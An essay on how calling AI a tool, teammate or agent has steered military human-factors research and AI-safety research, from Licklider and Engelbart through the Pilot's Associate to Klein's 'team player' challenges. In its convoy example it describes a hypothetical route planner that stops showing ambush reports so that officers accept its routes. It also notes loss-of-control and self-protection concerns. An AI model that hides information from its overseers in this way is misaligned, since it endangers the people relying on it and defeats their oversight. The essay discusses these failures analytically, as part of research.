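# How calling AI a tool, a teammate or an agent has steered defense and safety research

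## What the words tool, teammate and agent claim about a machine

People who build, buy and study artificial intelligence tend to call an AI system a tool that somebody uses, a teammate that works alongside people, or an agent that pursues goals. These words are older than today's language models. The US armed forces have paid for much of the research on how people work with machines, and their preferred word has changed more than once since the 1960s. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have argued about whether to build tools or agents.

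It is unclear whether the choice of word affects which failures researchers look for, which experiments they run and which rules they propose. The vocabulary may instead change only after engineers have built a new kind of machine and it has attracted funding. Telling these possibilities apart starts with identifying what a speaker claims about a machine by calling it a tool, a teammate or an agent.

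### Three framings

| | Tool | Teammate | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user | The organisation; people and machine share it | People supply it, but the system works out the steps and may end up pursuing something else |
| Who acts | The user, by means of the machine | People and machine, each in a role | The system |
| Who notices errors | The user | Each side watches the other | Someone overseeing the system from outside |
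| Who answers for harm | The user, or the maker of a defective product | Unclear, though in practice some human | In dispute among developer, operator and user |

Of the three words, "tool" makes the plainest claim. Its best-known advocate, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, wants users to have "powerful, but predictable and controllable devices for which they can take responsibility". In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) surveys the debate and quotes both Shneiderman and another advocate, Advait Sarkar, who remarks that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. McCarthy adds that people who see AI as a tool are a minority among those who design AI systems.

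Augmentation, a closely related idea, is the aim of raising what a person can do. The test is how well the person performs, not how much the machine does alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces Shneiderman's position back to a 1962 framework by the engineer Douglas Engelbart. Because augmentation is a standard of success rather than a description of a machine, a teammate could meet it too.

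Calling a machine a teammate gives it a role of its own. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pilot who trusts an autopilot with their life as casually as they would choose a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. They think the second case calls on habits that people evolved for cooperating with each other. In their account, a human-autonomy team needs a machine with real freedom to act, communication, and a way for the person to understand the machine's intentions. It also needs a shared mental model (matching expectations about the task and each other) and interdependence, so that each party's success depends on what the other does.

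Lyons and colleagues write that interdependence implies shared responsibility for getting the task done. That doesn't settle who is to blame for a death, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* lists ambiguity about responsibility among the drawbacks of the teammate metaphor.

Calling a system an agent drops the idea of partnership and describes the system as something that selects and carries out actions in pursuit of goals. A person may well have supplied the goal, but the worry is about what happens between the system receiving that goal and pursuing it.

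### A route for a supply convoy

Suppose an officer is leading a convoy of supply trucks down a main road when a warning appears on the map. The route-planning software recommends a detour, the officer agrees, and the detour leads into an ambush.

An investigator who thinks of the software as a tool will ask how the officer used it and what the screen showed. The officer may have misused it by using it in conditions its makers had ruled out, in which case the remedy is training. If the map showed a six-hour-old report in the same colour as a fresh one, the display was at fault and the map needs to be improved.

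Lyons and Stokes's *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 40 people chose convoy routes with advice from a human aid and from an automated map, which the paper calls a tool. Participants relied less on the human when the decision carried more risk. A follow-up, *Leading the Convoy*, gave the task to 126 undergraduates and 29 military participants, and the military group was more likely to take the route that neither source had recommended. Both studies measured reliance, meaning whose advice the person followed.

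When the machine is called a teammate, the investigator looks at what passed between it and the officer, including whether the software gave reasons for its suggestions and whether the officer had come to trust it more than its record deserved. Wright, Chen and colleagues studied both questions at the Army Research Laboratory as "human–agent teaming" in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them uncrewed, while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes, 66% of which were right. One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change, a second also got the reason, and a third got the reason and when the underlying report had come in.

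In an experiment where participants knew only about their current route, giving reasons reduced complacency, meaning that participants accepted fewer bad suggestions. Adding the time of the report brought complacency back, apparently because people found it ambiguous. In another experiment, where participants could also see what lay along the alternative route, the reasons made little difference. The aim throughout was trust calibration, which means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is.

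Now suppose the investigator thinks of the software as an agent. Even if the map was clear and the officer's trust was reasonable, the software may have pursued the wrong objective. If its developers trained it to maximise on-time deliveries, it may favour fast roads over safe ones. A more capable planner might learn that officers reject a route when they see ambush reports, and stop showing the reports. (This planner is hypothetical; RoboLeader was nothing like it.) A clearer display does not help much, since the planner controls what appears on it. The investigator wants to know what objective the training produced and what the software would do with more authority.

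All of these diagnoses could be true of the same ambush. But research groups have limited time and money, and a group that starts from one description will tend to look first for the failure that description implies.

### Three meanings of "agent"

In an 1897 case cited in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the British judge Lord Herschell complained that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". He was talking about law, and computer science has since made the problem worse. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that some definitions from the 1980s required an agent to be truthful or benevolent. At the other extreme, *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) observes that in the most basic sense anything that does anything is an agent.

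In human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, an agent is a partly self-directing machine. Wright and colleagues follow the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in defining an agent as something that perceives its surroundings through sensors and affects them through actuators. They place their experiment on a ten-step scale of levels of autonomy, which ranks systems by how much they do without a person. The scale runs from the human doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. RoboLeader, the agent in their experiment, is at step five, where the system acts on a suggestion only if the human approves.

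AI safety researchers usually use "agent" to mean something that pursues goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. The mouse ends up where it was heading with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If *q* changes to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change will now go left, and it counts as an agent because it adapts in this way. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would have done just as well at the start,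 but it isn't an agent because it would keep rolling right after the change.

The test also applies to convoy software. A planner with a fixed rule of avoiding any road that carries a warning fails if it keeps choosing detours after it receives reports that an enemy is laying ambushes on them. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat fails on its own, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently for a different heater. They say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, because the training process adapts but the trained system no longer does.

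Safety researchers care whether a system pursues goals because one that does so competently can go badly wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee, and because many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and protect itself. In the extreme outcome, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

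In the newest, commercial sense, an agent is a language model that takes actions with software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 such products. To be included, a product had to use software tools at least three times on its own, have permission to change things on a computer, handle vague instructions and run with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often does harm when a user acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. They add in a footnote that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand and imply no human-like intention. Meeting their criteria does not show that a product has a stable goal.

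Official definitions now blend these meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as one that plans towards goals and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. It covers only general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. RoboLeader would fit neither the definition nor the document's scope. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published since 1995 and finds autonomy in all of them. It suggests grading each system on its autonomy, effect on the world, goal complexity and generality. That seems more useful than arguing over which systems count as agents.

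### How a description could steer research

Funding is the most direct way these words steer research. If a funder's call for research proposals asks for work on "human-machine teaming", a proposal about how soldiers and software communicate fits the call, while a proposal for a better map looks off topic. Wright and colleagues open their report by tying human–agent teaming to the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan of the mid-2010s to stay ahead of its rivals through technology, so they knew the sponsor's vocabulary. It is harder to say whether that vocabulary changed their experiment. Other researchers have searched grant calls and abstracts for signs of such effects.

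These words also steer research more slowly, through the theory borrowed along with them. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) traced a much-cited definition of human-AI teaming through its references to psychological writing about teams of people. Researchers who adopt the definition tend to adopt the questions that come with it. McCarthy lists some that the teammate view has produced, including which cues make people sense a social presence and whether a team needs a shared identity. Nobody would think to ask these about a route calculator. The idea of a goal-pursuing agent borrows the economist's model of an actor that maximises utility, which leads researchers to ask what is being maximised.

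Researchers then turn these questions into measurements. Lyons and colleagues describe research that began by asking workers about technology they considered intelligent. About a third called it a teammate. The researchers went on to build scales to rate how benevolent, communicative or interdependent a machine seems. A laboratory can use such a scale to detect a machine that seems unfriendly, but not a friendly one with the wrong objective. Kenton and colleagues would look for the objective by changing the environment and watching whether the machine's behaviour shifts, but that test does not show whether an officer understands the screen.

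In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the role brings duties of loyalty and disclosure. *Governing AI Agents* warns that computer scientists define the word differently. A legislator who hears that a company has deployed "agents" may still think of those duties, whereas the word "tool" would have suggested a careless user or a defective product.

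### The words may be following

One rival explanation is that the technology changes first and people then find words for it. This explains the commercial use of "agent" well. A language model that could only write text can delete files once it has access to a computer. For Casper and colleagues, the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that "they can act". The timing also fits, since 24 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed came out or gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. In 2025, more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" as in the previous five years combined, an increase that the word itself probably didn't cause.

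Funders and researchers may also adopt a fashionable label and carry on as before, for example by calling a decision aid a teammate. Hughes and Habli supply the best evidence for this, partly by accident. At one stage of their review, they discarded 111 of 252 papers on human-AI teaming because the phrase meant only that a system contained humans and AI, without detail about how they worked together. Four of the 57 experimental papers that remained had no AI in the experiment. In the 54 studies they analysed, a common job for the human "teammate" was to accept or reject a recommendation (18 studies). The AI advised in 32 studies and managed anyone in only two. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), citing the same review, says that nearly half of this literature concerns an "assistant", with the user always making the first move.

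In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) call the debate over whether AI is a tool or a teammate "quite sterile" for people who have to build things. They propose "sidekick" instead, a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of the three worked. Under Army, Navy and Missile Defense Agency contracts, their team built sidekicks named ALFRED THE BUTLER, CHEWBACCA and MAVERICK. They say the metaphor led to design ideas they could not have reached otherwise. But their principles, such as preferring simplicity to cleverness and fitting in with the user's workflow, read like ordinary good interface design.

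In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) presented the system as an aid to "supervisory control" of several robots. By 2017 its label had changed to human–agent teaming. Much of what the 2017 study measured, including complacency and situation awareness, came from automation research of the 1980s and 1990s.

### What would count as evidence

The most natural evidence that wording steered research would be a dated change of wording followed by a change of programme, with no change in the technology in between. That last condition is hard to meet. Joseph Lyons was first author of both the 2011 convoy study and the 2021 review. The study treated the machine as a tool and measured reliance on it, while the review treated it as a potential teammate and covered intent, benevolence and shared mental models. But the technology had also changed. The study concerned a map and the review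 concerned drone wingmen, so the new wording may not explain the new topics.

Psychologists have avoided this problem by testing the same system with users under two labels, so that only the word differs. These tests are good evidence about how labels affect users, but much weaker evidence about funders and laboratories, because nobody assigns them to a label at random.

The remaining kind of evidence is a question that one community studies and another ignores. Wright and colleagues mention that an operator's goals and an agent's goals may diverge, but they measured trust, workload, awareness and complacency and did not examine the software's own objective. This gap alone proves little, because RoboLeader could only make suggestions and a human had to approve each one. An ignored question becomes evidence that a description influenced the research when the system could have failed in the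 way the researchers did not study.

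## Licklider's partner and Engelbart's instrument, 1960 to 1962

In the early 1960s two American researchers described much the same computers in different words. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a partnership between people and machines, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote of tools that extend what a person can do. Their texts appeared less than three years apart, and the Air Force helped pay for both. Because the machines and the funder were roughly the same, the two texts allow something close to a comparison of the descriptions alone, which later cases do not.

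### What Licklider wanted from a partner

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he counted as work. He was the only subject, which he admitted was an inadequate sample. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds seeing the answer. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved.

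Licklider published the exercise in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) and argued that machines could do most of that work better. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would do the "routinizable" work, such as turning a hypothesis into a model, testing it against data and plotting the result. It might also suggest a course of action or find a flaw in the user's reasoning. Licklider expected it to attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with a "clearly secondary status" in those areas.

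Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. He contrasted this with the "mechanically extended man", a phrase from a 1954 paper by J. D. North. In older systems of that kind, the operator supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extended the operator's arm or eye. He thought the newest military and industrial systems had gone wrong in the opposite direction. Their designers had aimed for full automation, and the remaining people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

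Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was willing to concede that in the distant future machines would do most of the thinking without people.

In one passage, Licklider came close to describing what AI safety researchers now call an agent. He observed that people give each other goals but give computers exact steps. He expected that computers would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. He saw this as an easier way to give instructions and did not ask what would happen if a machine reached the goal in a way its user did not want.

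### Engelbart's writing machine

Engelbart worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) he argued that anyone who can read, count or use a filing cabinet is already augmented. He therefore proposed improving the whole system, which he called H-LAM/T: a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, including computers. Language covers both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology is the person's procedures and strategies, and training makes the person skilled enough to use all three in practice.

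One of Engelbart's examples is an imaginary typewriter that adds an invisible code to each character it prints. The user runs a pencil-like stylus over a line of old text, and the machine types the line again. This saves some retyping, but it also changes how the writer works, who can now put thoughts down in any order and build the second draft out of pieces of the first. Because revising takes less work, the writer can also keep more elaborate files and follow more complicated trains of thought, and these call for further new procedures. He argued that someone who studied only the typewriter would miss most of the gain.

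To show how artifacts affect language, Engelbart made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick. A short sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter and 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting, and writing with the brick was slower and less precise. He suggested that if every pencil had been that unwieldy, commerce and government would have kept records differently and people would have devised symbols that needed less movement.

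Engelbart turned this into a hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols affect both their language and their capacity to think. It was a variation on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's idea that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart also mentioned the counter-argument that people who often need a concept will find an easier way to express it. This disagreement closely resembles the dispute over whether a word like "teammate" steers research or follows it. Engelbart's hypothesis also gives equipment a direct effect on language, though he claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for the hypothesis.

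### One Air Force office, two descriptions

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) helped fund the work behind both Licklider's paper and Engelbart's report. Licklider acknowledged in a first-page footnote that his background work had come largely out of contract AF 49(638)-355 with AFOSR, through its Behavioral Sciences Division. Engelbart prepared his report, numbered AFOSR-3223, for AFOSR's Directorate of Information Sciences under contract AF 49(638)-1024, and SRI shared the cost. In a memoir of the mid-1980s, published with *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, he recalled that the Air Force grant began by 1959 and was too small to cover full-time work, so SRI made up the difference from 1960.

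The same Air Force office supported a partnership and a set of tools at about the same time, though through different divisions, which complicates any simple claim that defense funders favour teammates. This doesn't show that the office had no preference, because researchers with very different ideas would have ended up with the same sponsor anyway. *Extending Interactivity* (2019) points out that scientists looking for money in the 1950s did best to ask the Department of Defense, since civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and the newly founded National Science Foundation had little to give. The acknowledgements also do not show whether any official weighed one description against the other.

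### Licklider as a funder

In late 1962 Licklider took charge of a new office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which let him fund the research he had called for. The office had the largest computer research budget of any federal agency, according to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), and Licklider divided the money among a handful of organisations. Eight of the first nine that the office funded in 1963 had some connection with time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He had argued in 1960 that this was needed because a large computer was too fast and too costly to sit idle while one person thought.

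The official label on this money sounded more military than the work it funded. Licklider referred to "the ARPA Command & Control Research office" in the *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network*, which he sent to his contractors in April 1963.

Engelbart applied quickly, and remembered "figuratively standing at the door" with his report and a proposal when Licklider arrived. He thought Licklider, who had advertised man-computer symbiosis as the new direction, could hardly turn the project down without contradicting himself. The money came by early 1963. Christina Engelbart, his daughter and business partner, writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit* that Licklider backed the project because its aims were so close to his own, and that he overrode colleagues who doubted that Palo Alto had enough programmers.

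Engelbart had proposed a local computer with an interactive workstation. Licklider funded him but asked him instead to connect a display to a computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, where another ARPA contractor was developing a time-sharing system. The arrangement later included a data link, managed at Engelbart's end by a small computer, a model that cost well over $100,000. Engelbart said the first year produced very little. Licklider offered more money, but not enough to pay for both a small staff and a suitable computer.

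Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, then found additional funds, which paid for tests of devices for pointing at things on a screen. The mouse, which Engelbart had sketched and his colleague Bill English had built, performed best. An SRI report on the wider programme lists AFOSR, ARPA, the Air Force Electronic Systems Division and SRI among its supporters.

Licklider plainly steered research as a funder, but he did so through his commitment to time-sharing rather than his preferred word, symbiosis. That word does seem to have helped Engelbart get funded, even though Engelbart's own word was augmentation.

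Engelbart had more trouble with vocabulary when he dealt with other researchers. Around 1960 he looked for allies in established fields, including artificial intelligence, but people immediately translated his purpose into the terms of their own discipline. He found the results "remarkably pallid and limited". One specialist in information retrieval grew angry when Engelbart would not agree that his project was information retrieval. Engelbart was recalling this some 25 years later and had reason to blame his critics, but his account is direct testimony that an established description can make a new project look smaller than its author intends.

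### Did they found rival traditions?

The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* traces the "original schism" in research on people and computers to Licklider and Engelbart. In this reading, Licklider proposed a "co-equal" partnership that led to autonomous teammates, while Engelbart proposed an environment under human control that led to the "supertool" Ben Shneiderman defends today.

Some of Licklider's and Engelbart's wording supports the contrast between partner and instrument. Licklider rejected the idea of the machine as a mere extension of its operator, and he hoped people would one day think with a computer as they do with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Engelbart called the computer a tool in his abstract, but he also held that any amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of person, methods and equipment.

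"Co-equal" is wrong, though, because in Licklider's scheme people choose the goals and judge the machine's contributions. His remark about a colleague comes at the end of a complaint about delay. He imagines a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow, and receives 20 feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over. He mainly admires how quickly one can talk with a colleague.

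Engelbart's machine takes a more active part in the work than a hand tool does. He describes an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". When the architect checks for glare, the clerk works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In a longer fictional scene, a user named Joe starts a procedure for naming and defining a new concept, and the computer leads him through it with a series of questions. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". He and his fellow researchers also have the clerk look for inconsistencies in their arguments and point out weak statements. Engelbart adds that the clerk is much less intelligent than any human helper they would hire.

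In both texts, a person sets the goal and the machine catches some of the person's mistakes. The research each man asked for does not fit the labels "partner" and "instrument" either. Licklider's prerequisites for a partnership were time-sharing, memory, programming languages, and displays and controls, rather than studies of trust or shared responsibility. Engelbart wanted to redesign people's methods and training as well as their equipment. He recommended starting with four to six programmers who would develop aids for their own work and use each improvement to make the next.

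Engelbart credited Licklider with "the most general clear case for the modern computer", and the Computer History Museum calls Licklider and Taylor his "fellow travelers". Both Engelbart and Licklider were arguing against the ordinary computing of their day. Licklider objected to machines that could only work through problems fully specified in advance. In his funding proposal of March 1962, Engelbart objected to the stereotype of the computer as only a mathematical instrument, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's summary. Neither was choosing between a teammate and a tool, although later writers who did face that choice have projected it onto the early 1960s.

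Licklider and Engelbart differed about how long people would be needed. Licklider thought machines would probably be able to do the work without human partners eventually. Engelbart set no time limit and expected people to keep fitting better machines into their own ways of working.

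## From the Pilot's Associate to the automated "team player", 1983 to 2004

In 1983 Licklider's old agency, by then renamed DARPA, began Strategic Computing, a programme to develop machine intelligence for military use. One of its projects, the Pilot's Associate, aimed to give the pilot of a single-seat fighter an electronic version of the crew that a larger aircraft carries. Designers had already begun to talk about an "electronic crewmember" and a "black box back seater", according to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), and the project gave them money to try to build one.

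### A crew for a single-seat fighter

The project existed partly because DARPA needed something to show Congress, and legislators could picture an electronic crew member more easily than a faster processor. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund general advances and let the uses follow. The director, Robert Cooper, thought nobody in Washington would pay for that, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper built the pitch around the three military systems in that title, each with a target date.

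At an October 1985 workshop, John Retelle, DARPA's manager for the Pilot's Associate, called the system "a surrogate crew of sorts", with rules based on the work of copilots, flight engineers and electronic warfare officers. He said it would assist the pilot rather than act in his place, and that these were not "R2-D2" crew members. But he expected it to carry out some urgent tactics partly or fully by itself. His talk appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986).

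The design combined several expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One monitored the aircraft, diagnosed faults and predicted how they would affect the mission. Another combined sensor readings to work out who else was in the area, what they intended and, in Retelle's words, "who is going to kill me first". A mission planner reworked the route, for instance when a controller told a pilot flying at 200 feet at night to avoid the next valley. A tactics planner advised whether to attack or evade. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe these as two assessors and two planners, joined to the pilot by an interface that managed the displays. By 1990 the design also had an executive program to coordinate the rest.

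Coordinating the expert systems was a problem from the start. Retelle imagined a pilot facing an engine fire, several unidentified radars, an order to fly somewhere else and two incoming missiles all at once, and asked which expert system should get the pilot's attention first.

Contract work began in 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air-to-air version and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for an air-to-ground one. Both companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the much larger contract for the Air Force's next fighter. Air Force engineers in Ohio did most of the direct planning.

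In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan, advised on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data and ran at about the same speed.

Faster computers would have fixed the delay, and the planners were counting on them, but other faults were harder to fix. The expert systems had separate objectives and sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice, so Lockheed's engineers built a "plan and goal graph" to infer what the pilot was trying to do and keep the advice consistent with it. The software also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict accurately where they would lead. According to the Good Science Project, hopes for a working cockpit system ended in about 1991. Sheila Banks and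 Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager, wrote that year that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

### "The pilot is in charge"

At a 1990 workshop, Lizza and three colleagues described the intended relationship between pilot and system. The first of their "Principles of Interaction" was that the pilot is in charge. The pilot could approve or reject a plan explicitly, decide before take-off, reject it by flying differently, or ignore it and know what would follow. Controlling the system had to take less effort than the system saved. The system also had to monitor the pilot. Ordinary cockpit automation requires the pilot to monitor the machine, a job that Lizza and colleagues thought people do badly and dislike.

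Before a flight, pilots would use a planning program to choose which tasks the associate could take over, and at which stages of the mission. Lizza and colleagues compared this to the unwritten "contract" that two human crew members develop as they fly together. They also drew on the way pilots sometimes tell a weak back-seater to go "cold mike", which means to keep working but stop talking. The associate would need to go quiet at the right times too.

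The software therefore had many of a crew member's duties but no authority of its own. But because it could take over tasks when the pilot was busy, the pilot would not always know who was doing what, and Lizza and colleagues listed this as an open question. They also noticed that both demonstrations had required little action from the pilot, and asked whether the aircraft needed one at all. They thought some missions might not need a pilot but most would, since sensors and the software that interpreted their data were still too limited.

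### Can a pilot and a computer be a team?

In April 1987 US Air Force representatives gave a paper in London and Swansea that included a section on how a pilot and an electronic crewmember might share work. Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether the two could be called a team, and why anyone needed the pilot. American, British and German researchers continued the discussion and organised a 1988 workshop subtitled "Can They Work Together?". Meetings followed in 1990 ("Is the Team Maturing?") and 1994 ("Can We Trust the Team?").

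This is fairly direct evidence that a description produced a research topic. An audience that had heard about a route planner and a display manager would have had little reason to ask whether they made a team. The order of events also fits, since the organisers wrote that in 1988 "only the words were mentioned" on trust and teamwork, whereas by 1990 one paper had a mathematical model relating trust to the accuracy of the human, the machine and the two together. However, some of the worries participants raised in 1990 would have existed without any talk of crew members, because they concerned aircraft already in service. Participants cited over-reliance and under-reliance on existing systems, and problems with a descent mode on the Airbus A320.

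Some participants doubted the comparison with a human crew. One said that the military chain of command had no "associates", though others disputed this. Another pointed out that crew members communicate a great deal with a glance, which a computer cannot do. One discussion group accepted that the pilot could not always be in control, and thought this needed a policy decision as much as research.

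According to the Defence Research Agency's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), aircrew by 1994 were willing to accept the electronic crewmember as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. In the keynote address, Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force said that as a squadron commander he had let crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar only because the pilot could monitor the radar and override it. He would not have trusted the electronics alone. He also recalled that Tornado crews over Baghdad had drawn strength from having another human on board, which he said electronics could not replace.

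At the same meeting, a British team reported what aircrew thought of its Mission Management Aid after watching a scripted demonstration. The aircrew immediately accepted that the machine could manage fuel and time, but almost all of them refused to give it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position or for electronic warfare. They were judging the same machine task by task rather than deciding whether it was a teammate.

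### The Army's associate

Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell told the 1994 workshop that the Pilot's Associate had been the first working example of an "associate relationship", in which a person and a computer solve problems together and either can take the initiative, but the computer is subordinate. The Army was by then paying for a helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. A two-person crew raised a new difficulty, because helping one member might require the software to "command" the other. Miller and Riley proposed that the software should follow the existing chain of command.

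The Army programme was to last five years and cost $80 million, more than three times DARPA's two original awards. Boeing led it, and Lockheed Martin developed decision-aiding technology, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program* (1999). *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the part that pilots saw. The software inferred what the crew was doing from their actions and from events outside, then rearranged the displays to match. If an unexpected threat appeared, for example, it replaced navigation symbols with threat symbols and zoomed in on the area. Four small buttons showed the software's estimate of the current stage of the mission and of the most urgent task for the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. The crew could press the buttons to correct it.

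Four crews of two tested the system in a simulator in early 1998. They flew some missions with the associate and some with the same advanced equipment but no associate. Their workload on a standard questionnaire averaged 46 points with the associate and 57 without it. The pilots reported overriding the associate now and then. They could have turned off any of its display functions, but all eight left every one on throughout the full-length missions.

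These were the pilots' opinions, since Miller and Hannen had not finished analysing measured performance. The test also left out the function that most resembled teamwork. The design let the software decide whether the pilot, the copilot or the machine should do a task, but the developers had no time or money to include this in the simulation. The pilots' approval was therefore mainly for how well the software managed the displays.

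### Automation that acted without telling anyone

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying why pilots had trouble with the automation they already had. *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems*, a review of such problems, takes the phrase "automation surprises" from a 1994 paper by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. Typical cases involve the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) summarises the classic finding that this system often leaves pilots wondering what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

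Training or a clearer screen might help in any one of these cases, but Woods and others concluded that designers also needed a different standard for the machine. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to step in. An autopilot could lack both properties even if it flew perfectly.

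### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues extended this standard by asking what people need from each other when they work together. They start from an agreement, usually unspoken, that they call the Basic Compact. Each party intends to work with the others, gives up some short-term goals for shared ones, and gives warning before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour.

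The parties must also be predictable to each other, which comes from long experience together or, where staff change often, from written procedures. They must be directable, so that each can redirect the others as conditions change. Finally, they need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander and a staff member both had access to this information, but the commander couldn't tell whether the staff member had noticed it, so he called to check.

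The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. The table groups them by the requirement each mainly serves and keeps the original numbers.

| Requirement | Challenge | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | 1. Basic Compact | Accept the shared goals and its role, and signal when it cannot carry on |
| | 7. Goal negotiation | Make its goals known and revise them when the situation changes |
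| Mutual predictability | 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what people intend and whether they are in difficulty |
| | 3. Predictability | Act as people expect, and anticipate what they will do |
| | 5. Revealing status and intentions | Show its state, its limits and its next actions |
| | 6. Interpreting signals | Read the signs that people give of their own state and plans |
| Directability | 4. Directability | Let people change its behaviour and set bounds on it |
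| | 8. Collaboration | Treat every plan as provisional and open to revision |
| Common ground | 9. Attention management | Direct people to what matters without flooding them |
| | 10. Cost control | Keep down the time and effort that coordination takes |

Some of these requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to the machine. To keep machines directable, Klein and colleagues favour "policies", rules that limit what a machine may do and that people can change during operation. A policy needs no new code and doesn't rely on the software it restricts to comply. They also criticise ordinary planning software because it takes in a set of goals and produces a supposedly complete plan, which leaves nothing to negotiate.

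They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. They thought future systems might become team members in the way that a young child or a novice can, taking instructions literally and anticipating poorly. They also mentioned the view of Woods and Charles Billings that people will always coordinate better than machines, so teams that combine the two will always be hard to design.

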